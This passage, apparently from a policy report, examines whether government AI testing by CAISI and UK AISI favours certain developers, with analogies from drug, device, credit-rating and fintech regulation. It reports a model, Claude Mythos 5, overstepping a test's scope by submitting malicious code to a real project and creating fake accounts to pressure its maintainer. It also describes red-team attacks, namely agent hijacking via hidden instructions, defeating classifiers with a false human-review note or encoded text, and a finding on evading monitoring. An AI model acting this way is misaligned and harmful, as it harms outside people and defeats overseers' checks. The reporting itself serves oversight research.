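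The greater danger for Anthropic was that private customers would leave too. Hegseth's first announcement covered all business with military contractors, which include many of the largest American companies. Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban to the California court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

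### The litigation so far

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The older law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled that the designation under this law was illegal. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a proper hearing and interpreted "supply chain risk" too broadly. She also wrote that the Pentagon can still choose any AI vendor. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

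The second law dates from 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under it. On September 25 the court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read this law more broadly, as covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, even without a bad motive. The majority found such a risk because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing limits on how customers use its product.

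Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

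If the majority's reading stands, every AI developer could face the same treatment, because all of them shape their models through training. A long and clean testing record would not protect a developer, since the ruling is based on what the developer could do to future versions.

### Tests that feed into federal buying

On March 18, 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum with GSA that connects its work to purchasing more directly than any testing agreement does. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help GSA and other agencies measure the performance and security of models on USAi. It will also help write "methodological guidelines for pre-deployment assessments". MeriTalk reports that CAISI will select and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. GSA describes USAi as a place for staff to explore models before making procurement decisions,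 so the test results could easily influence what agencies buy.

NIST's announcement contains no promise that firms with testing agreements will get a place on USAi or a higher score. The timing is also evidence against simple favouritism, since in March CAISI had announced agreements with only two developers, and GSA had removed one of them from USAi 19 days earlier.

CAISI's staff know their partners' models well and may choose benchmarks that resemble the work those models already do, which would give the partners a subtler advantage. A newcomer would also have to get onto the platform before its model could score well there. But a fair comparison of performance would help a small developer with a good model, because agencies that ran such tests would have less reason to rely on a famous name. Researchers could separate these effects if GSA published the scores along with each agency's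 later purchases.

The clearest proof of a procurement advantage would be a tender that required a CAISI or UK AISI test, or gave bidders extra points for one. The GSA memorandum creates no such rule. Hegseth's order of January 9, by contrast, did set a condition of sale. It applied to every AI contract in his department, and the one leading developer known to have refused it lost its business there.

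### The British memoranda

The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). Each covers both safety research with UK AISI and plans to use the company's products in public services or science. Ministers announced the Anthropic memorandum and the institute's new name in the same press release.

A memorandum of this kind gives the company regular contact with officials who are looking for ways to use AI. A rival without one has to find such contacts itself. The memorandum records intentions and doesn't oblige the government to buy anything or the company to hand over a particular model, as the Mythos 5.1 launch showed.

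At least one project followed the UK government's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which contains UK AISI, chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government's website, starting with help for jobseekers. But the government had already tried out a chatbot built on an OpenAI model in 2024, before it had a memorandum with either company. Officials may sign memoranda with firms whose products they already want.

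The British arrangement deserves more suspicion than the American one in one respect. The same department tests the models, promotes their adoption and sometimes buys them, so a harsh finding from UK AISI could embarrass other officials in the department. There is no public evidence that this conflict of interest has changed a test or a purchase.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Most of what CAISI learns about its partners' unreleased models stays private, but it publishes detailed evaluations of their Chinese rivals' models. If these evaluations steer customers away from Chinese models, CAISI's partners benefit from tests of their rivals' products as well as their own.

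In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4. The American models did better on nearly all of the 19 benchmarks, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page for an AI agent to follow. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

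Lutnick used the results to warn that relying on DeepSeek is "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). His warning sounds more like advice to customers than a scientific finding, and CAISI's mandate includes representing American interests abroad. The published numbers could still be accurate, but an evaluator with this mandate should expect outsiders to check its choice of benchmarks closely.

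Later evaluations were more favourable. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. It rated the model's overall abilities level with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but it seemed more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI would probably not have published these findings if it only wanted to discredit Chinese products.

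CAISI and UK AISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. One test was ExploitBench, which, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Kimi scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) gives more of the results:

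| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in full control over what code runs, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

Kimi finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45% (95% confidence interval). Outsiders also can't repeat the comparison because the American models were unnamed. But the gaps on ExploitBench are large enough that these problems probably don't change the ranking.

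David Sacks, the White House adviser, cited the assessment as proof that "panic" over Kimi should stop and that light regulation was working. This was a strange use of a hacking test, since a hospital choosing a model to summarise records may be better off with one that can't break into networks. The result was also soon out of date. By September an American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which in April Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

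Private buyers seem to have taken little notice of CAISI's warnings. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November, after a seven-month investigation, that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. Companies choose them for their low prices, easy customisation and strong performance. CAISI had found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more than American ones for similar work. The two findings cover different models and dates, and a company that runs a model on its own hardware has different costs from one that buys access. But if customers had trusted CAISI's cost comparison and applied it to Chinese models in general, adoption should have slowed.

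The US Navy and NASA both told staff to stop using DeepSeek in January 2025 over security and privacy concerns, eight months before CAISI published its evaluation. CAISI's evaluations may have made it easier to keep or extend such bans, but showing that would require a purchasing decision that cites the results. Even then, the ban would protect every American developer, including those without a testing agreement.

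### What a comparison of six firms can show

A testing agreement was neither necessary nor sufficient for winning federal business. Google and xAI won without one, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon work despite having one. An agreement may still have given a company a modest advantage, such as a better chance in a close contest.

Counting winners also can't show whether testing agreements helped developers win contracts. In July 2025, two of the six developers in the first table, Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreements, and four of the six, including both of them, held the $200 million awards. If the Pentagon had picked four winners at random, both would have been chosen 40% of the time, in 6 of the 15 possible sets. If only those two had won, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 15, or 6.7%. That is still above the 5% limit that researchers normally use, and no other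 pattern of awards among these six firms could have met it.

The Pentagon chose firms that had powerful models, large engineering teams and usually some experience with federal customers, and CAISI chose its partners in much the same way. These selection criteria complicate the comparison, and so does politics. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, worked in the Trump administration until May 2025 but fell out publicly with the president a few weeks before xAI's award, so it is unclear whether his connections helped or hurt the company.

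Records of individual purchases would be better evidence than data on more firms or more years. If officials write down why they preferred one bidder, a single file could show whether they mentioned a CAISI test and how much weight they gave it. The Pentagon used a type of agreement that avoids many ordinary purchasing rules for OpenAI's 2025 award, so the file on that award may contain less than usual. GSA's conventional purchases and any complaints from losing bidders are probably the best places to start.

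## Safety work and disclosure when the government is the tester

Federal buyers have shown little sign of rewarding developers for having testing agreements, so the main case for these agreements is safety. Government testers have found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies report fixing them. But the agreements could also narrow the companies' safety work, discourage them from sharing bad news, or give them an argument against other rules.

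### Weaknesses that government testers found

CAISI's best-documented discovery is a pair of new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI staff first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, because other protections blocked them. The staff then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent, which worked about half the time. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session, and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

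Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's staff learn how the system worked, but they attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. Their discovery is therefore better evidence for a continuing relationship with the developer than for a single test before launch.

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests and answers. UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone trying to develop an attack that beat the whole system would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before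 they succeeded.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives similar examples. Government testers got past early classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched the weakness. The testers also found a way to encode harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, which should also stop related attacks.

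Fewer fixes are documented from 2026. UK AISI warned OpenAI about missing summaries of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and CAISI tested the new safeguard that Anthropic built for Fable 5. Government testers had helped examine Fable 5 before launch, but it was Amazon that later found the weakness the safeguard addresses.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies, which chose what to publicise. NIST credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the two companies' posts for the details, so its statement doesn't independently confirm their claims. The companies' own staff or private testers might also have found some of the flaws eventually. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' sessions, and the accounts are specific enough to be credible.

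These benefits could also affect competition. The AI Security Institute says one of the two purposes of this work is to help "leading developers" secure their systems. Those developers get months of expert attention that a start-up without an agreement would have to buy or do without. Some of the benefit does spread to other developers. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that any developer could build similar safeguards with the agency.

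### Safety work outside the tests

In the economic model of tested and untested effort, government testing reduces work on untested dangers if the two kinds of work compete, and increases it if they help each other. Either effect could apply to many dangers, because the tests mainly cover threats to national security.

Developers examine more than the government tests do. In its list of voluntary commitments, Anthropic names the two institutes and the research organisation METR as outside evaluators. It separately lists advice from outside specialists, research on emerging risks such as AI that does its own research and development, and tests with experts on a variety of policy topics. OpenAI's safety report on Astra also includes work by both private laboratories and UK AISI. Companies could neglect the risks that government tests leave out, but they might cover those risks just as well,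 or just as badly, if there were no government tests.

OpenAI's account contains some evidence that the two kinds of work help each other. When the company built protections for AI agents, it used lessons from its safeguards against biological misuse, which UK AISI helped to test. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent also threatened ordinary users' accounts, so fixing them protected against more than the national-security threats in CAISI's mandate.

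But the tests also take engineers' time. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for UK AISI, and its staff met the testers about once a week from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical periods. If the same engineers would otherwise have worked on preventing bad medical advice, for example, the tests displaced that work. Neither company reports how many hours its staff spent or what they would have done instead.

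None of these company or institute accounts measures a change in a developer's own safety spending or testing. The closest figure is OpenAI's count of more than 5,000 hours in three campaigns to test its biological safeguards. Without a comparable figure from before the agreements, or one for risks outside the tests, this count can't show whether government testing added to the company's effort, replaced part of it or moved it elsewhere.

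Even with good records, comparing the growth of tested and untested safety work could mislead researchers. Suppose a developer has 100 people working on tested risks and 100 on untested ones, and each team would have grown to 120 without an agreement. Because of the agreement, the company moves 20 people from untested to tested work, leaving teams of 140 and 100. The tested team has grown by 40 and the untested team hasn't grown, so a researcher who subtracted one from the other would conclude that testing had added 40 people. The true gain in tested work is 20, and total safety work hasn't changed. A study would need figures for both teams, and preferably for similar developers that signed agreements at different times.

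### When a finding could take a product off the market

CAISI's parent department can also take a model off the market, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if what they disclose to CAISI can trigger enforcement.

The incentive can be written as a simple condition. Suppose a developer discovers a weakness in its model and can report it to CAISI, whose help in fixing it is worth v. The report leads to a shutdown with probability q, and a shutdown costs C. If the developer stays silent, somebody else reports the weakness with probability r, and officials then order a shutdown with probability k. Reporting pays if

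v > (q − rk)C

Suppose C is $230 million, the rough estimate for the loss of Fable, and CAISI's help is worth $1 million. If nobody else would ever find the weakness, the developer should report it only if the chance of a shutdown is below about 0.4%. With these numbers, even a small chance of a shutdown could stop a company from reporting.

But outsiders also find weaknesses, as Amazon did. If officials are three times as likely to shut down a model when the developer has hidden the problem, the developer is better off reporting it whenever the chance of outside discovery exceeds one in three, even if CAISI's help is worth nothing. Silence is safer before release, because fewer outsiders can examine the model. But delaying a launch usually costs less than withdrawing a product that customers already use, so there is also less reason to stay silent.

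A worried developer could keep its agreement but give testers less access. OpenAI gave UK AISI the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors and turned off some protections during tests. Anthropic supplied unprotected models, its classifiers' scores and a record of known vulnerabilities. Both companies say this kind of access made the tests more effective. If a developer withheld it, testers would find fewer problems, but customers would still see that a government had tested the model.

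Most of the visible evidence from the months after the Fable shutdown suggests that companies became more open with the government. Anthropic promised it more early access, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6. But both companies were under pressure at the time, and their public promises don't show what they left out of private meetings. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September, though a request from the White House explains that decision better than fear of a bad test result.

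Trump's AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). This requirement would cover an escape or a break-in, but perhaps not a weakness that nobody has yet exploited.

The clearest loss of public information so far came in June, when the government reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The Kimi K3 assessment still came out in July, but without the names of the American models. Keeping results private may make American developers more willing to share, since they won't lose customers over bad results. But it also removes one of the main reasons to expect testing to help a good but little-known competitor.

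### Testing in exchange for relief from state law

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed an explicit exchange to the White House (Lehane, 2025). Developers could work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. The government would evaluate models, help to develop technical standards and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, participants would get protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of advanced models. The proposal also included "glide paths" to government contracts.

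This would have deliberately created a procurement advantage. The proposal included start-ups and described relief from state rules as a benefit for companies of all sizes, so it wasn't openly designed for large developers. But a large developer can more easily spare staff to work with federal agencies, and OpenAI already had a testing agreement. Lehane acknowledged that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

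OpenAI (2025) made a narrower request to California in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that August. It asked the state to consider developers compliant with state requirements if they signed a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency or joined a parallel framework such as the European Union's code of practice. In a post about the letter, OpenAI gave CAISI as an example of such an agency.

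The weakness of this idea is that a developer could sign an agreement without passing a test. CAISI can't make a developer fix the problems it finds. California would have accepted a promise to cooperate in place of duties it could enforce. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had CAISI agreements at the time, so other developers would have needed to sign one or use the European route.

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as a way to support both safety and innovation.

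Congress has considered other ways to give developers relief from state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block for three years any state law that specifically regulates AI model development. One section of the draft calls this the "federalization" of state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with state laws.

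The draft would also create a voluntary testing programme, but developers wouldn't have to join it to get relief from state law. The largest developers would instead face federal rules, including an audit by a licensed independent organisation every six months. This is a much better exchange for the public than the one OpenAI proposed, because the duties don't depend on developers choosing to cooperate. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but argues that its sweeping block on state laws makes it harmful overall.

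The draft's federal duties would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so it would free smaller firms from some state rules without adding federal ones. That counts against the worry about entrenchment. However, the draft would also have CAISI receive incident reports and let its director order extra audits. This would make CAISI partly an enforcer, and developers might become more careful about what they volunteer in ordinary tests.

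OpenAI has since moved towards supporting stronger state rules. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. A company that wanted federal testing only to avoid state rules would be unlikely to make that request. But OpenAI could also support stricter rules because it expects to meet them more easily than its rivals, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs.

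### CAISI and the White House

CAISI may depend on the White House at least as much as on the companies it tests. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

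Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Neither account shows that anyone has changed a finding, and a government can reasonably want its technical staff near decision-makers. But the Atlantic Council wanted CAISI to lead government evaluations partly because a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent than an intelligence agency running a classified test. That advantage shrinks if CAISI answers to the White House and doesn't publish its results.

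CAISI is also poorly placed to resist pressure. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has done both jobs since.

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Anthropic took in that much about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The computing power and staff that Anthropic promised after the Fable shutdown make better tests possible, but a tester that relies on a company's computers and employees has more to lose if the company withdraws them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That would serve OpenAI's interests if it wants a single federal tester, but the added resources would also make CAISI less dependent on developers.

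### The US request to see models first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that the policy was justified "because they're American companies".

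Anthropic seems to have complied by withholding Mythos 5.1. When it announced the model, the company said that only certain American organisations could use it and that it was working with the US government to add foreign partners.

UK AISI's access therefore depends on the US government as well as on the developers. Good relations with the developers can't fully remove that weakness, since the government can restrict those companies too. The request also threatened to delay a second opinion. If CAISI missed something, or officials wanted a different answer, UK AISI might not see the model until after launch.

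The administration had reversed the request by October 11, 17 days after Politico revealed it, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times based on the Telegraph's reporting. American developers could again share unreleased models with the institute without defying the White House. The reversal limits the damage, but it came too late for the institute to examine Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Critical findings from UK AISI

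UK AISI has embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic, which we would not expect if it softened its findings to keep its access. For example, OpenAI's own safety report included UK AISI's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

A more serious example began with a routine hacking test on July 25, 2026. On August 3, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had exceeded the permitted scope in some cases. The institute's October analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

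UK AISI published this about a month after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, when the institute had an obvious reason to be polite. The institute also disclosed a problem with its own test, which had given the models internet access. This is good evidence that it will publish findings a developer would dislike.

This disclosure is weaker evidence that UK AISI never softens a finding, because a model's interference with a real software project would have been hard to keep private. Routine results are easier to tone down, since only the institute and the developer may know about them. To check whether this happens, Parliament could have an independent reviewer compare a sample of the institute's private reports with its published ones, without releasing anything useful to attackers.

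## Natural experiments in medicine, credit ratings and financial technology

It is hard to find two AI developers that differ only in whether a government tested them. Medicine and finance offer better evidence, because regulators there have approved hundreds of similar products or officially recognised a firm on a known date. Such events are natural experiments when they divide firms into groups almost at random. The studies of credit ratings and financial technology below come fairly close to this. The two studies of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are further from it, because firms partly choose whether to be first in a market.

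### New drugs

Early-entrant protection means that a regulator treats the first firms in a market niche better than later ones. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed mathematically that a regulator with no favourites can produce this pattern, although people usually suspect that the first firms have captured the regulator by lobbying it.

Carpenter's regulator wants to avoid approving a dangerous drug, but it also faces pressure from patients who need treatment. Before the clinical trials, it expects a new drug to be about as dangerous as other drugs, with average danger m and variance s. After trials of length t that produce harm x, its best estimate of the drug's danger is

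estimated danger = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

where σ² measures how much chance affects the results. As t grows, the estimate depends more on the trials and less on what the regulator expected beforehand. Approving a bad drug damages the regulator's reputation even if it later recalls the drug, so it keeps waiting until the estimate falls below a limit. The limit is higher for drugs with a larger political benefit, and those drugs therefore get through sooner.

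Each earlier drug for the same disease reduces this benefit, because Carpenter assumes that patients with a working treatment stop pressing for new ones. If L people have the disease and drug i cures a share γᵢ of them, the benefit of the Nth drug is proportional to

L × γ_N × (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × … × (1 − γ_{N−1})

Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and every drug cures 40% of them. The first drug cures 40,000 people, the second cures 24,000 of those who remain, and the third cures 14,400, so the regulator has less reason to hurry each time. A second drug that cured 60% would still help only 36,000 of the remaining patients, so the regulator would take longer to review it than the less effective first drug, even if both were equally dangerous. To bring a larger benefit than the first drug, the second must cure a share of the remaining patients greater than γ₁/(1 − γ₁), where γ₁ is the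 share the first drug cures. Here that is 67%. If the first drug cures at least half of all patients, no second drug can bring a larger benefit.

Established firms also have an advantage in this model because the regulator knows them. Carpenter sets the regulator's uncertainty about an unknown firm's safety at 1. If a firm has M products, all approved, that uncertainty falls to 1/(1 + M), or 0.2 after four approvals. The regulator then has less to learn and decides sooner. A familiar firm with a somewhat worse safety record than average can get a faster decision than an unknown firm.

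Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested the prediction about early entrants on 1,080 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved after firms submitted them between 1950 and 2006. They used duration analysis to estimate how different factors changed the time until approval. Later entrants waited longer. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months of expected approval time. Because the measure is logarithmic, moving from first place to second counts as much as moving from fifth to tenth, which fits the model's prediction that the second firm suffers the largest extra delay.

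The pattern held over the whole period and in many subsamples. Its strength depended heavily on the disease and much less on characteristics of the firms, which is more consistent with pressure from patients than with regulatory capture. The pattern seems to have grown stronger after 1962, when Congress required firms to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. It did not change after a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies for reviews, which is some evidence against the idea that a tester favours incumbents once it relies on industry money.

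The main problem with this inference is that late entrants may have submitted weaker or more complicated evidence, which would slow any careful reviewer. The sample also excludes drugs that the FDA never approved, so if late entrants failed more often, the 3.6-month gap understates their disadvantage.

Other evidence suggests that firms matter more. Overcoming Bias' *FDA Serves Status* quotes a study of 884 drug applications from 1990 to 2004, in which firms in the top 15% for scientific standing spent about 200 days less in review than a firm of median standing. Product quality apparently explained little of the difference. That difference is about 6.6 months, so a firm's reputation may matter more than its place in the queue. But scientific standing isn't the same as lobbying power, and Carpenter's familiarity argument predicts some such advantage even without regulatory capture.

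Approval rules can also discourage small firms from developing products at all. Carpenter cites a 1990 study by Thomas, which found that the 1962 law reduced innovation more among small drug companies than large ones. Researchers at the Mercatus Center found about one fewer drug in development in disease categories where past reviews had taken three months longer. This is only a correlation, and hard-to-treat diseases could have both slow reviews and few candidate drugs.

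### New medical devices

The first firm to enter a medical device category waits longer for approval than those that follow. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, used FDA records to compare the first device in each category with later ones under the agency's strictest approval process, which covers high-risk products such as implants. OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015) gives the sample as 847 approvals in 249 categories between 1977 and 2007.

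Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than followers, which implies waits of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. Stern estimated that the delay costs a pioneer at least 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market, because money already spent on development earns nothing in the meantime. Stern calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Stern found that technological novelty was largely unrelated to approval time. Pioneers seemed to be delayed much more by uncertainty about what an application should contain, and in what format. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014), an earlier version of the work, reported that later entrants' approval times fell by about 40% once the FDA had published formal guidance for their type of device. A pioneer and the FDA therefore work out together what evidence is enough, and if the FDA publishes the answer,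 the pioneer's competitors can use it without repeating that work.

The delay seems to affect which firms enter new categories first. Firms with little money were 25% to 52% less common among pioneers, depending on the measure. The delay may have deterred them, but small firms may also avoid new categories because the research itself is expensive.

The main weakness of the comparison is that Stern's sample includes only devices that the FDA approved. If many pioneers gave up after a long wait, the true delay was longer than 7.2 months. If the FDA mostly rejected followers whose reviews were already running long, the gap between approved devices would overstate the delay. First devices may also have carried risks that a measure of technological novelty doesn't capture, and those risks would justify a longer review.

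A slow review usually takes away only part of a device pioneer's lead, so going first can still be worthwhile. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* puts the delay at 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, which implies roughly three to four years without a rival. Many pioneers go longer without one. Rathi and colleagues (2023) found that only about two-fifths of firms with the first therapeutic device of its kind, approved between 2001 and 2018, later faced a competitor.

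*Regulating the Innovators*, a newer study by Rogers, uses FDA records linked to patents and health-insurance claims to examine what happens when the FDA makes its review of a type of device less demanding. Lighter review led to more and better inventions, especially from smaller and less experienced firms. More firms entered the market, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe adverse events did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where firms faced greater legal liability. The FDA probably chose types of device that it already considered fairly safe, so these results don't show that lighter review would work equally well for the riskiest products.

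Testing also has benefits that a count of delays does not measure. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town compared American medical device rules with Europe's less demanding ones. Stricter testing raised the cost of entry but gave buyers more information about quality. In their estimated model, US policy was indistinguishable from the policy that maximises the total gain to buyers and sellers. Both this result and Rogers's can be true, because Rogers studied products for which the FDA had decided it could require less.

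### A fourth official credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. American financial rules give legal force only to ratings from agencies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises. For instance, a rule may limit an investor to bonds above a certain grade, or require an insurer to hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings.

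In February 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). Investors could already read DBRS's ratings, so the main change was that the ratings now counted under the rules. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) compared bond yields, the return investors demand, before and after this decision. If the rules mattered, yields should have fallen for companies that DBRS rated more highly than the other agencies did.

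A DBRS rating one notch higher, the smallest step on the scale, was associated with a reduction of 0.39 percentage points in a company's borrowing cost. On $500 million of debt, that saves about $2 million a year. Most of the effect came from cases where DBRS gave a better rating than its competitors. The effect was larger near the line between investment-grade and riskier bonds, where many of the rules apply.

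This pattern helps separate two explanations. If investors took the SEC's decision as evidence that DBRS was good at its job, a low rating from DBRS should have raised a company's borrowing costs about as much as a high rating lowered them. The other explanation is that the rules themselves affected borrowing costs, and rules can treat good and bad ratings differently. Under a rule that uses a bond's second-best rating, for example, an extra good rating can move the bond into a better class, but an extra bad one can't move it down.

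The study still depends on one decision in one month. DBRS might have noticed before the other agencies did that some companies' finances were improving, and the yields on those companies' bonds would then have fallen anyway. The larger effect near the investment-grade line makes this less likely, because improving companies exist at every grade. However, 39 basis points is an average from one unusual event, and recognizing another agency could have had a much smaller or larger effect.

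### The UK's supervised testing scheme for financial start-ups

The UK Financial Conduct Authority runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms test new financial products on real customers for a limited time under its supervision. The regulator admits applicants in groups. More than fifty countries have copied the idea.

New financial firms often struggle to raise money because investors can't easily judge their products or predict how regulators will treat them, as VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) studied whether admission to a regulatory sandbox helps firms raise money. Firms entered in groups at different times. Because the regulator looks for promising firms, the study compared firms already in the sandbox with similar ones that had not yet entered.

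Firms raised 15% more capital after they entered a regulatory sandbox, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. A firm with a 10% chance of raising money, for example, would then have a 15% chance. The gain was larger for smaller and younger firms, which investors know least about. Admitted firms were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. An earlier version of the paper, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, reported the same 15% and called it significant, so late changes to the analysis did not produce the estimate.

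Timing is the main threat to this result. A start-up may apply to the sandbox when its product is ready, which is also when it would look for investors. Comparing early groups with later ones doesn't fully solve this, because firms in the later groups may not have been ready yet. The larger gain for young firms fits the idea that admission reassures investors, but young firms also change quickly with or without a regulator's help.

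Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence of positive externalities, or benefits beyond the firms in the scheme. This makes it less likely that the 15% came entirely from investors moving money from excluded firms to admitted ones, which would have helped the scheme's members without helping the industry.

### Who gained from approval

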